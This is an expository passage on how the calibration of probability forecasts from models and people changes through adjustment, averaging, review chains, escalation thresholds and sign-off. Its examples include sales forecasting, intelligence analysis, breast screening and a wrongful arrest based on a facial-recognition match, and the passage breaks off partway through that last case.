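Combining a person's answer with a model's forecast can also count the same evidence twice. One of the formulas assumes that the person's answer depends on the truth but is otherwise unrelated to the model's. Suppose a model gives a diagnosis an 80% probability, and a person who is right 80% of the time agrees with it. If that assumption holds, their odds of 4 to 1 multiply to 16 to 1, or about 94%. If the person read the same evidence in the same way as the model, the probability should stay at 80%.

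Nalisnick and colleagues tested this formula on 28,997 human classifications of photographs that the model also saw. They varied the model's calibration and found that the combination was most accurate when the model's calibration error was 0.22, even though better-calibrated versions were available. In another test, on skin lesions, the model saw only the image, and a simulated person knew only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location. The best-calibrated model gave the best combination in that test. So improving a model's calibration may not improve the joint result unless the person has separate evidence.

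Assigning each case to either the person or the model avoids merging their forecasts, but the system that assigns cases must identify those where the person is better. If the person's advantage comes from information the system lacks, such as what a doctor has learned from treating a patient for years, the system will still assign some cases wrongly, however well it is built.

### What happens when company staff override forecasts

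The longest records of people adjusting model forecasts come from businesses that forecast sales. These forecasts are quantities rather than probabilities, so the records measure accuracy and bias but not calibration. They still show what people do with a model's forecast when adjusting it is part of their job.

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies based in Britain: a drug company, a food company, a maker of cleaning products and a retailer. Software forecast the sales of each product, and staff could change the figure. An earlier version of the research, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, reports that staff changed 19% of the forecasts overall. The share ranged from 8% for one of the retailer's product groups to 92% at the food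 company. Errors, as a percentage of actual sales, were as follows:

| Staff's change | Average error before | Average error after | Median error before | Median error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Retailer, raised | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| Retailer, lowered | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

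Lowering the forecasts helped on every measure. When the manufacturers' staff raised them, the median error fell slightly but the average error rose by more than a third, because some of the increases were far too large. Measuring error as a percentage of actual sales exaggerates the contrast a little, because a forecast can be too high by any amount but too low by at most 100%.

The most likely cause is optimism. About a third of the manufacturers' increases were in the wrong direction, meaning sales turned out lower than the software had forecast, and another third were in the right direction but too large. The researchers checked whether staff had expected promotions to take effect sooner than they did, but found no sign of this.

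Large changes were more likely to help than small ones. Among the manufacturers' increases, the larger half were in the right direction 74% of the time and the smaller half only 55%. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, suggest that people need courage to make a large change, so they do it only when they have good information. They think staff often make small changes to show that they're doing their job. They also report one consultant's observation that staff in review meetings change more of the early forecasts than the later ones, because people get tired.

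Across all the forecasts that the manufacturers' staff changed, the average error fell by 3.6 percentage points. By a rough calculation from the published figures, cancelling every upward adjustment would have lowered it by about 9 points instead. Banning upward adjustments would still be crude, because some of them reflected real knowledge.

Fildes and Goodwin found part of the reason the retailer's results looked so bad. Its staff were often estimating how much stock would keep the shelves from running empty, rather than how much would sell, so they might raise a forecast of 500 units to 550 and still call the result a forecast. Anyone who later read such a figure as a prediction would expect too much, as with the military planning judgments in the British dossier on Iraq.

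Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025) found a similar pattern in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, which analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of the products. Increases were again more likely to do harm, and large reductions were especially helpful. The researchers found only weak evidence that staff made good use of information the software lacked, which is the main argument for letting them intervene.

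The problem persists when the forecasts come from AI. Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl (2022) studied how planners changed an AI system's forecasts in *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting*. The data covered 30 million forecasts for a large European grocery retailer, according to *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, a summary from KLU, the university where two of the researchers worked. On average, the planners' changes didn't improve accuracy, and optimism was again a cause. The AI label may matter too. McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026) report in *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* that managers react more strongly to errors from an AI system than to errors from a traditional model that performs identically.

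The best evidence for overrides concerns profit. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* describes a large field experiment at a chain selling spare parts, where an algorithm used forecasts to set stock levels. Letting merchants override those forecasts raised profit by 4.92% on average, compared with leaving the algorithm alone. The study also supports an older observation that more accurate forecasts don't necessarily bring more profit. For example, a merchant might raise the forecast for a high-margin part because running out would be expensive. That could help the business but make the forecast less accurate for the next person who uses it.

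### Measuring each layer

Companies can find out which of their review steps help by calculating forecast value added, the change in forecast error that one step causes. *FVA* (Gilliland, 2013) counts it as positive when the error falls. In an illustration by Gilliland, who then worked for the software company SAS, a naive forecast that repeats the last period's sales has an error of 50%. Forecasting software cuts this to 40%, a value added of 10 percentage points. A manager's override then raises the error to 42%, a value added of −2 points.

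The comparison includes a naive forecast because the software might not improve accuracy either. At the retailer that Fildes and colleagues studied, using the previous week's sales as the forecast was more accurate than the software's forecasts, whether or not staff had adjusted them.

The same method works for probabilities. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance of lateness to 100 deliveries and 30% to another 100, and is calibrated. Three people then handle the figures:

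1. An analyst phones the suppliers of the first 100. The calls justify raising 50 of them to 90% and lowering the other 50 to 50%, and 45 and 25 of these deliveries do turn out late.
2. A supervisor who thinks the analyst is too relaxed adds ten points to everything.
3. An approver marks everything above 50% as "late" and everything else as "on time", which the next reader takes as 100% and 0%.

| Step | Brier score | Value added by this step | Value added since the model |
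|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.21 | – | – |
| Analyst | 0.19 | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| Supervisor | 0.20 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| Approver | 0.30 | −0.10 | −0.09 |

Someone who compared only the first and last rows would conclude that human review was harmful, and might remove the analyst, who made the only improvement. The supervisor's error is easy to fix because it is the same ten points every time. Recalibrating the approver's verdicts to 70% and 30% would bring the score back to 0.21, but it wouldn't recover what the analyst learned, so the approver's error can't be fully undone.

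Gilliland warns that small differences can be due to chance. The supervisor's difference of 0.01 has a standard error of about 0.006 with these 200 deliveries, so the company would need more cases before blaming the supervisor. The approver's difference of 0.10 is much too large to be due to chance.

A company can also use the measure to discourage pointless changes. Eric Wilson, who ran forecasting at the mattress company Tempur-Pedic, stopped making salespeople adjust every forecast and challenged them to "beat the nerd in the corner" instead. According to Gilliland, this reduced the changes people had been making only because the process required them.

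### Adding a second human reviewer

The studies by Steyvers and colleagues and by Agarwal and colleagues both stopped after one person had judged the model's answer. In the four British companies, a committee usually agreed on each final forecast, and staff said that senior managers didn't change it afterwards. So these studies can't show how a second human review affects a probability that has already been reviewed once.

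The weights from the fact-checking experiment suggest what might happen when two reviewers act in turn. Suppose each gives the figure they receive a weight of 0.8 and their own evidence a weight of 1.6. In the final log-odds, the model's figure has a weight of 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8), the first reviewer's evidence 1.28 (1.6 × 0.8), and the second reviewer's evidence 1.6. If all three had independent evidence, each should have a weight of 1, but here the second reviewer's evidence counts two and a half times as much as the model's figure.

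If neither reviewer finds any evidence, a model's 90% falls to 80% after two reviews, or to 54% with the radiologists' weights. Repeated rewriting can pull a judgment towards the middle in a similar way. If both reviewers do find evidence, the result could be overconfident in the direction the evidence points, especially if they read the same file and so count the same evidence twice. These results assume that the second reviewer treats the first reviewer's figure as the first treated the model's, but a junior analyst may be much more reluctant to overrule a supervisor than to overrule a machine.

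## Does combining calibrated judgments give a calibrated result?

Combining calibrated judgments usually doesn't give a calibrated result. The average of several calibrated forecasts of the same event is normally underconfident, because it doesn't reflect everything the forecasters know between them. Moving the average further from 50% can correct this, but it can do harm in a review chain, because the reviewers have all read the same model's output and partly repeat it. Combining calibrated forecasts of separate events into a calibrated forecast of the whole also requires knowing how often the events occur together.

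### Why an average is underconfident

Suppose that half of all deliveries are late, and two assessors look into one delivery separately. One phones the supplier and the other checks the port's records, and each estimates a 70% chance that it will be late. If their evidence is independent, their odds of 7 to 3 multiply to 49 to 9, or 84%, whereas averaging their forecasts gives 70%.

The error persists over many cases. Suppose the two assess 1,000 deliveries, each always answers 70% or 30%, and both are calibrated:

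| The two forecasts | Deliveries | Average forecast | Late deliveries | Share late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 70% | 290 | 70% | 245 | 84% |
| One 70%, one 30% | 420 | 50% | 210 | 50% |
| Both 30% | 290 | 30% | 45 | 16% |

Each assessor gives 500 deliveries a 70% chance of being late, and 350 of them are late, so each assessor is calibrated at 70%. But the average is 70% only when both assessors give 70%, and more than 70% of those deliveries are late.

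Averaging still helps here. Each assessor has a Brier score of 0.21, and the average has a score of 0.193. Recalibrating the average to 84%, 50% and 16% would lower the score to 0.181.

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that if two or more calibrated forecasts sometimes differ, any weighted average that gives weight to at least two of them is uncalibrated. The average also lacks sharpness, meaning that it stays closer to the overall rate than the combined information justifies.

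For two forecasts, a short calculation shows why. Call them p₁ and p₂, let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let the average be p = wp₁ + (1 − w)p₂. When a forecast is calibrated, the mean of Y times the forecast equals the mean of the forecast squared. If p were calibrated too, the mean of p(Y − p) would therefore be zero. But because p₁ and p₂ are calibrated, it works out as:

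**mean of p(Y − p) = w(1 − w) × mean of (p₁ − p₂)²**

The right-hand side is zero only if the two forecasts are always the same. Otherwise it is positive, so events tend to happen more often than a high average suggests and less often than a low one suggests. The more the forecasters disagree, the larger the error. *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* (2014) likewise reports that averages become more underconfident as a crowd becomes more diverse.

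The theorem applies only to calibrated forecasters. If both assessors exaggerated, writing 84% where their own evidence supported 70% and 16% where it supported 30%, their average would be perfectly calibrated. Training them to stop exaggerating would improve each assessor's calibration but make the average less calibrated.

Forecasts of quantities have the same problem. Suppose one forecaster expects sales of 90 and another 110, each with a standard deviation of 10. Averaging the two distributions gives a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of about 14, so the combined forecast is vaguer than either original. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, warns that averaging whole distributions can lose both calibration and sharpness.

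Ranjan and Gneiting's remedy is to average the forecasts and then adjust the result using the cumulative distribution function of the beta distribution, a curve with two parameters. When both parameters are 1, the average doesn't change. When both are 3, 70% becomes 84%, 30% becomes 16%, and 50% stays the same, which is almost exactly the correction the two assessors need. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) extends the method from yes-or-no events to quantities, and notes that applying it to a single forecast is ordinary recalibration. Weather researchers have used it to combine two forecasts of the time until an event, although *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) notes that plain averaging remains more common. One reason may be that plain averaging doesn't have to be fitted to past outcomes.

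### Pushing the average outwards

Extremizing is a simpler version of the same correction. It moves an average away from 50%, commonly by multiplying the average's log-odds by a constant. For the two assessors, the right constant is 2, because their log-odds should be added and averaging halves the sum. For ten independent assessors who all start from even odds and agree, it would be 10. If all ten had the same evidence, it would be 1, and the average would need no correction.

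Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) give another reason to extremize in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*. Random errors near the ends of the probability scale can't be symmetrical, since no forecast can fall below 0% or exceed 100%. Suppose the evidence supports 95%, and two assessors err by one unit of log-odds in opposite directions. Their forecasts would be 87% and 98%, which average 93%, whereas averaging their log-odds would give 95%. Averaging log-odds corrects the distortion from random error but not the one from separate evidence, since two forecasts of 70% still average 70%.

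The best-known evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, which recruited volunteers for the forecasting tournament that Friedman and colleagues studied. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) reports that extremizing generally improved the project's averaged forecasts. The individual volunteers were, if anything, slightly overconfident, so the averages' underconfidence didn't come from them. But the averages of superforecaster teams often needed little or no extremizing, and groups that rated their own expertise more highly also seemed to need less. The paper's explanation is that people with more information also have more of it in common. Once each member of a team knows most of what the others know, their agreement is no longer a reason to make the average more extreme.

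So the right constant for one group can be wrong for another. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, a post on an effective altruism forum, objects that the constant is one more number for the forecaster to choose. A constant that performed well on past questions may have been tuned to those questions.

Moving an average further from 50% can also be the wrong direction. Suppose only 5% of deliveries are lost, and two assessors with independent evidence each raise the figure for one delivery to 10%. Each has roughly doubled the odds, so their combined evidence supports 19%. Multiplying the log-odds of 10% by two would instead give about 1%. The average should move away from the 5% that both assessors started from, even though that brings it closer to 50%. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) examines more generally when a forecaster should make an average less extreme.

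An average can also be underconfident because the individual judgments were. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* argues that intelligence training, which warns analysts about overconfidence but hardly mentions underconfidence, may simply make them more timid. The Canadian analysts were already underconfident before anyone averaged their forecasts. To correct them, Mandel and Barnes tried a version of their log-odds formula that staff could apply without a calculator. It moves most forecasts one step further from 50% on the analysts' nine-point scale, so 60% becomes 75% and 75% becomes 90%. This cut the typical gap between the forecasts and how often the events happened to 4.6 percentage points, nearly as small as with the exact formula. But it also turns 90% into 100%, and a manager might reasonably refuse to tell a minister that an event is certain when the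 analyst called it very likely.

### When everyone has read the same model output

In a review chain, three people who all say 70% may only be repeating a model's 70%. Extremizing their combined estimate as if they had judged independently would raise it to 93%.

If the reviewers add evidence of their own, the correct method is to count the model's evidence once. Suppose the case starts at even odds, and each reviewer correctly adds some separate evidence to the model's log-odds, M. Two reviewers then report log-odds of L₁ and L₂. Both figures include M, so adding them would count it twice, and the combined log-odds should be:

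**L₁ + L₂ − M**

Each further reviewer adds another L and subtracts another M. For a model that gives 70%, this produces:

| Both reviewers report | Average | Combined as if independent | Model counted once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 87% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 70% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 49% |

In the last row, each reviewer has found a reason to doubt the model. Both still think the event is more likely than not, but their doubts together lower its probability to about 50%. Extremizing pushes the average of their estimates away from 50%, which raises it when it should fall. The correction should instead push the average away from the model's 70%, because that is the figure they have all seen.

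The formula works only if the chain has kept the model's original figure. It also assumes that reviewers give each piece of evidence its proper weight. Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checkers did not, giving the model a weight of 0.8 and their own evidence 1.6. If two such reviewers had separate evidence, averaging their log-odds would give every piece of evidence a weight of 0.8, which is only slightly too cautious. The formula would give their own evidence a weight of 1.6 and produce an overconfident result. A plain average can therefore be a sensible choice for reviewers who overrate their own evidence, but if both found the same thing, the average would still give it a weight of 1.6.

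Shared evidence is most dangerous when the model is wrong, because everyone who relies on it may then be wrong at the same time. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports a randomised experiment in which some trainee teachers saw an AI recommendation before judging a scenario, others made their own judgment first, and another group had no AI. When the advice was misleading, the odds of a correct answer among people who saw it first were 0.58 times those in the group without AI. If half the answers in the group without AI were right, about 37% would be right among people who saw the advice first. People who judged first did about as well as the group without AI, but the comparison is not clean because the two groups also reviewed their answers differently.

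People's confidence barely indicated that they had been misled. Those who saw the misleading advice first averaged 65% confidence in their wrong answers, compared with 63% for those who judged first. Because they were wrong more often, their confidence exceeded their accuracy by 32 percentage points, compared with 17 for those who judged first. A supervisor who received several of their answers would have seen people agreeing with ordinary confidence, and could easily have mistaken this for corroboration.

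Agreement can mislead in the same way when several reports trace back to one source, as many did before the Iraq war, or when different models make the same errors. To combine these judgments properly, a supervisor needs to know what each is based on, which a list of probabilities doesn't show.

### Parts and wholes

So far, all the assessors have been judging the same event. A supervisor often has to combine judgments about different events, such as whether each of ten suppliers will fail this month and hold up a factory. If each has a 10% chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If the suppliers always fail together, the chance is 10%. If no two ever fail in the same month, the chance is 100%. All ten forecasts can be perfectly calibrated in each case.

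Most real risks are partly correlated. Suppose a port strike affects one month in five, and each supplier's risk of failure is 30% in those months and 5% in the others. Each supplier still fails in 10% of months overall. A company that assumed the failures were independent would overestimate the chance of at least one failure, which is now about 52%, and greatly underestimate the chance of four or more, which rises from 1.3% to about 7%.

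Hierarchical forecasting deals with forecasts in which figures for the parts have to agree with a figure for the whole. A retailer, for example, might forecast sales for each shop, each region and the country. Different people or models often produce these forecasts, so the figures rarely add up. Adjusting them so that they add up is called reconciliation.

The simplest methods use forecasts from only one level, either adding up the shops' forecasts or dividing the national forecast among the shops. Other methods use every level. Suppose two shops expect to sell 100 and 120 units, while head office expects them to sell 250 in total. The shops' forecasts add up to 220, which is 30 less than head office's. The smallest changes that make the figures agree, measured by the sum of the squared changes, add 10 to each shop's forecast and subtract 10 from head office's, giving 110, 130 and 240. If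 past records show that head office is usually more accurate than the shops, a better method changes head office's forecast less.

The new total of 240 is a weighted average, with one third of the weight on the shops' combined 220 and two thirds on head office's 250. Reconciliation can therefore improve accuracy for the same reason averaging does. If both forecasts of the total have a typical error of 10 units and their errors are unrelated, the reconciled total has a typical error of about 7.5. If head office based its forecast on the shops' reports, the two errors may be the same, in which case the typical error stays at 10.

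This matters when the forecasts include ranges as well as single figures. Forecasters can reconcile whole distributions by simulating many possible outcomes for all the shops and the total together, then adjusting each outcome so that the shops add up to the total. The adjusted forecasts always agree with one another, but the width of the final range depends on how the errors are linked in the simulation. In the example, if the errors are bell-shaped and the simulation wrongly treats them as unrelated, its 90% range would contain the true total only about 78% of the time.

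The opposite mistake, treating independent quantities as if they rise and fall together, makes a range too wide. Suppose ten shops each forecast sales of 100, with a 90% range of 84 to 116. Adding up the lower and upper ends gives 840 to 1,160 for the total. That is right if the shops all have good and bad months together, but if their sales are independent, the correct 90% range is about 948 to 1,052.

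For probabilities, agreement between the parts and the whole is an even weaker test. If ten suppliers each have a 10% risk of failing, the chance that at least one fails could be anywhere from 10% to 100%. Reconciliation could correct a manager's estimate of 5%, but it couldn't show whether 20% or 65% was closer to the truth. That requires a record of how often suppliers failed in the same month, not just each supplier's failure rate.

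### Correcting analysts' figures or changing how they work

Researchers have tested a similar repair on intelligence analysts' judgments. They compared it with the agencies' usual approach of giving analysts a structured procedure to follow. The best known of these procedures is the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), devised by the CIA analyst Richards Heuer. An analyst using ACH writes the hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, rates how consistent each item is with each hypothesis, and prefers the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

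*Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) reviews several tests of ACH. In one, 50 British intelligence analysts judged which of four fictional tribes a detainee belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, were in each tribe. Half the analysts had just been trained in ACH and used it, while the others worked as they liked.

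The analysts' probabilities for the four tribes should have added up to 100%, but on average they totaled 154% without ACH and 177% with it. Two of the tribes were friendly and two were hostile, and when the same analysts gave probabilities for "friendly" and "hostile", the totals were 98% and 95%, respectively. People often give specific possibilities a higher total probability than the general one that covers them. A supervisor would therefore have received very different probabilities depending on whether they asked about the tribes or the two groups.

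ACH didn't make analysts' probabilities more accurate. They were off by an average of 26 percentage points with ACH and 21 without, a difference that could be due to chance. ACH did help analysts recognise which characteristics were informative. Their ratings of usefulness had a correlation of 0.68 with a statistical measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 for analysts who didn't use ACH. But within the ACH group, analysts who judged the usefulness of the evidence better gave hardly more accurate probabilities.

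The researchers then replaced each analyst's four figures with the closest set that added up to 100%. For example, 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% add up to 120%, so each loses five points. The correction cut the average error across both groups from 23 points to 15. Averaging the corrected figures of all 50 analysts cut it to 9, 61% below the original. Most of the gain from averaging came with the first few analysts, and each analyst added after the third brought no significant further improvement.

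Part of these gains came just from making the figures add up, since correcting random numbers in the same way cut their error from 33 points to 21. By a calculation from the published figures, giving every tribe 25% would have produced an error of 13.5 points, less than the typical analyst's error after correction. Using each tribe's share of the population would have produced an error of 9.5 points, almost as low as the error from averaging all 50 analysts. Still, larger groups of analysts ranked the four tribes better than smaller ones, and larger groups of random numbers didn't, so the analysts' figures did contain some information that averaging could bring out.

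The experiment also measured accuracy against a calculated answer, which assumed that the characteristics were independent within each tribe. It couldn't test calibration because it had only one detainee and no record of outcomes. An analyst's figures can add up to 100% and still be badly calibrated.

Later work broadly supports the comparison. *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) tested ACH against a procedure that splits Bayes' theorem into steps. Neither made people more accurate, but correcting and averaging their probabilities afterwards made the estimates much more accurate. According to Karvetski and Mandel, the averaged judgments in that experiment were more accurate before people used ACH than after, and the difference grew with group size. In their own experiment, they gave 227 Canadian graduates vaguer evidence, closer to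 what real analysts receive, such as a tip from a "fairly reliable" informant. ACH again failed to make people's probabilities more consistent.

Inconsistency may be a sign of poor reasoning, so one option is to give more weight to people whose figures add up. With the British analysts, this did slightly worse than weighting everyone equally. Collins, Mandel and Karvetski (2023) found some support for such weighting, but also found that it sometimes reduces accuracy, especially when it strongly favours the most consistent people.

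None of these methods removes the problem of shared evidence. Karvetski and colleagues' experiment included two perfectly correlated clues, so anyone who knew one gained no information from the other. People using ACH tended to rate them as two independent pieces of evidence. This tendency became stronger when the researchers made the duplication more obvious.

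## What do escalation and sign-off do to stated probabilities?

Escalation can make calibrated probabilities miscalibrated even if nobody changes them, because reviewers usually send up the cases where the model is more likely to be wrong. Sign-off then replaces the probability with a yes or a no, and people later in the chain may treat a yes that was good enough for one purpose, such as opening an inquiry, as good enough for another, such as making an arrest.

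### How selection breaks calibration

Suppose a model gives 1,000 of its answers a 90% chance of being right, and 900 of them are right. A first reviewer clears 610 answers and escalates the rest:

| | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers marked 90% | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| Cleared | 600 | 10 | 98% |
| Escalated | 300 | 90 | 77% |

The next reviewer sees 390 answers marked 90%, but only 77% of them are right. The 90% label is now 13 points too high for the escalated answers and 8 points too low for the cleared ones.

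The first reviewer's decisions add information about which answers are right. The Brier score would fall from 0.09 to 0.079, but only if someone relabeled the signed-off answers 98% and the escalated ones 77%. This reviewer escalated a third of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones, so escalation multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 0.33/0.9, or 0.37. For an answer marked 90%, odds of 9 to 1 become 3.3 to 1, which is 77%. If the reviewer sorts other cases equally well, an escalated answer marked 60% is about 36% likely to be right.

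Escalation doesn't change calibration if it depends only on the stated probability. If a rule escalates every answer that a calibrated model marks below 80%, those marked 70% are still right 70% of the time. But the model's average accuracy will be much lower on the escalated cases than overall, which can surprise a reviewer who knows only the overall figure. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes a system for labelling e-commerce data that sends each item to a basic model, a reasoning model or a person. The basic model was right on 68% of all items but on only 40% of those sent to people. For half of the items sent to people, neither model had the right answer.

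Selection also distorts what people learn about the model. A senior reviewer who sees only escalated cases will find that the judgments the model gave 90% are right 77% of the time, and may then distrust it on cases that nobody would have escalated. A recalibration rule fitted only to escalated cases has the same problem, and those may be the only cases with recorded outcomes.

### Picking the highest estimate

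A related error arises when someone picks the highest of several estimates. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, consider three options that are all worth zero. An analyst estimates each value with a random error that has mean zero and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so whoever chooses that option should expect to be disappointed by that much.

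The curse is weaker when the options' true values differ, because the analyst picks the best one more often. If the true values are one unit apart, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time, and the expected disappointment is 0.54. The original paper reported an expected disappointment of 0.22 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected.

A chain that passes on the most alarming figure has the same problem. The two calibrated assessors each gave 1,000 deliveries either a 70% or a 30% chance of being late. If a supervisor always reports the higher figure, 710 deliveries are marked 70%, but only 455 of them (64%) are late.

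Smith and Winkler propose using Bayesian methods to adjust each estimate before comparing them. This pulls the estimates towards the average for such options. If true values vary as much as the errors do, the right adjustment halves each estimate's distance from that average. If all the estimates are equally reliable, the analyst still picks the same option but no longer expects too much from it. A calibrated probability already includes this adjustment, so sorting unrelated cases by calibrated probability and escalating the highest doesn't harm their calibration.

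### Setting a threshold for review

Many automated systems use a confidence threshold in place of the first reviewer. If the model's confidence is above the threshold, the system acts on the answer, and otherwise a person reviews it. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) sets the threshold by comparing the fixed cost of a review with the expected cost of acting without one, which is the chance of an error times the cost of an error. If an error costs 100 and a review costs 5, the system should act alone whenever the chance of error is below 5%.

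For this choice, calibration matters only near the threshold. If answers marked 99% are right 97% of the time, the system is still correct to act on them without review. But if answers marked 96% are right only 90% of the time, acting on each one without review costs 10 in expected errors and saves only 5 in review. A manager who wants to predict the total number of errors needs good calibration above the threshold too.

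The calculation also assumes that reviewers are always right, although the paper warns that deferring to a person isn't a guaranteed improvement. If reviewers get 8% of escalated cases wrong, the expected cost of a review is 5 + 8 = 13, and the system should act alone up to a 13% chance of error. The 8% has to be measured on escalated cases, because they are harder than ordinary ones and reviewers' error rate on ordinary cases would probably be too low.

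Good calibration isn't enough to make a threshold useful. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, compared eight ways of scoring a small open model's answers to 10,705 questions, nearly all of them about the content of a given passage. The model answered 81% correctly. They then calculated how many answers a system could accept without review while keeping the accepted answers 95% accurate. Four of the eight scores show the pattern:

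| Source of the score | Calibration error | Answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier that reads the model's internal state | 0.22 | 62.1% |
| The average probability of the words in the answer | 0.11 | 15.4% |
| Laya, a separate model built for yes-or-no judgments | 0.07 | 0.2% |
| The model's own stated confidence | 0.07 | 0% |

The worst calibrated of these four scores was by far the most useful, because it best separated right answers from wrong ones. Its probabilities were too low, and a standard recalibration cut its calibration error from 0.22 to 0.006 without changing the order of the answers. The model's stated confidence took only eight values, mostly close to its overall accuracy. This kept its calibration error low but meant that a threshold could barely separate the answers.

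### How much people still have to review

Even with the best score, people would have to review 38% of the answers in Alves and Vermeersch's test. About 43% of those answers were wrong, compared with 19% overall, so the score did select answers that were more likely to be wrong. On six datasets that the classifier hadn't been trained on, the model was right only 65% of the time, and people would have to review 79% of its answers.

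In *Pinocchio* (2026), Hayes, Pal and colleagues trained a separate model to judge other models' answers without access to their internal states. Its inputs were the question, any accompanying images, the answer and the name of the model that gave it. They tested it on difficult benchmark questions, about half of which the models had answered correctly. Reviewers who started with the most doubtful answers had to check 79% of all answers to reach 95% accuracy. With *Sem-Detect* (2026), a system for detecting AI-written peer reviews, people had to check only 21% of cases to reach 94.7% accuracy on the rest. The share of cases people must check varies too much between tasks for an organisation to borrow a figure from someone else's test.

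*Sem-Detect* calls its confidence scores well calibrated because they averaged 0.91 for correct predictions and 0.72 for incorrect ones. That gap is evidence of resolution, not calibration, because a system could show the same gap and still be far too confident.

Poor calibration can also waste reviewers' time. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) tested a process in which a model worked out the sequence of treatments each patient had received and people reviewed the doubtful cases. Because the model's stated confidence was too low, a team relying on it would have had to review 84% of the patients before its estimate of the remaining error fell below 5%. The actual error was already below 5% after the team had reviewed about 63%.

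### Arbitration in breast screening

Breast screening provides some of the best data on what later reviewers do with an AI's findings, because follow-up eventually reveals most of the cancers. In the UK's national programme, two readers examine each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration. Some centres also arbitrate when both readers want a recall.

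Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, replaced the second reader with Google's AI on past mammograms from 45,602 women. Pairs of readers then arbitrated the cases together, as they would in a clinic. The pairs overruled the AI on 93 women with cancer whom it had correctly flagged. The original screening had found 13 of these cancers, symptoms revealed 28 before the next screening, and the next screening found the other 52. The pairs also overruled the AI on 2,307 (74%) of the 3,124 women without cancer whom it had flagged.

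By a rough calculation from the published detection rates, the AI had flagged about 105 of the 371 cancers that the original screening didn't find. The pairs overruled about 80 of those flags, or three quarters. They dismissed these correct flags about as often as false ones, and the flags brought no clear gain in early detection.

The pairs had some good reasons to doubt the AI's flags. For 36 of the 84 overruled cancers with a recorded location, the AI had marked only the wrong places. Many of the others would have been hard for anyone to see. Three quarters of the 93 women had earlier mammograms, which the readers could compare with the new ones but the AI could not. The pairs may have dismissed flags because they saw no change.

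The AI calculated a score for each suspicious area, but the pairs of readers saw only boxes around areas that scored above a threshold. An area just over the threshold therefore looked the same as one the AI rated highly suspicious. Warren and colleagues suggest showing readers the AI's confidence in each area, though they didn't test this.

Overall, the arrangement worked about as well as two human readers. It found 49.2% of the cancers, compared with 48.0%, and cleared 96.8% of the women without cancer, compared with 96.5%. The detection rates look low because they include cancers that appeared up to three years later. People read half as many mammograms in the first round, but the number of arbitrations rose by 53%.

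In a smaller study with a much higher proportion of cancers than normal screening, reviewers kept most of the correct marks. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, had four radiologists review marks that either an AI or another radiologist had made on mammograms from 220 women. The reviewers dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked, but they were better at correcting the AI's mistakes than a colleague's. When first readings were equally accurate, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the first reading came from the AI. Reviewers corrected an error in 19.1% of cases when they knew whether the AI or a radiologist had made the marks, compared with 13.6% when they didn't know.

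A flag is also weaker evidence if other people have already cleared the case. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (the GEMINI study), an AI flagged 1,345 cases for an additional human review, in addition to routine reading. Reviewers recalled 55 of these women, and 11 had cancer. That is one cancer per five recalls, which was normal for the centre, but only one per 122 flags.

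### When a lead becomes an arrest

The probability needed to justify a yes depends on what the yes will lead to. A 5% chance that someone committed fraud may justify checking where they were that day, but not arresting them. A facial-recognition match is normally supposed to be only a reason to investigate further, but police have sometimes treated it as grounds for arrest.

The arrest of Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, went through several agencies:

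1. In April and May 2025, a person with a fake US Army identity card withdrew thousands of dollars in a series of bank frauds, according to WITN's *Grandmother says she was wrongfully put in jail for a crime* (2026).
2. Police in West Fargo, North Dakota, ran an image through Clearview AI, a facial-recognition service. According to the police chief in neighbouring Fargo, whom PPC Land's *AI facial recognition locked up the wrong woman for 5 months* quotes, it identified "a potential suspect with similar features" to Lipps.
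3. West Fargo police shared the connection with Fargo police, at their request. They told MPR News (2026) that their own detectives didn't have enough evidence to charge anyone in the West Fargo case.
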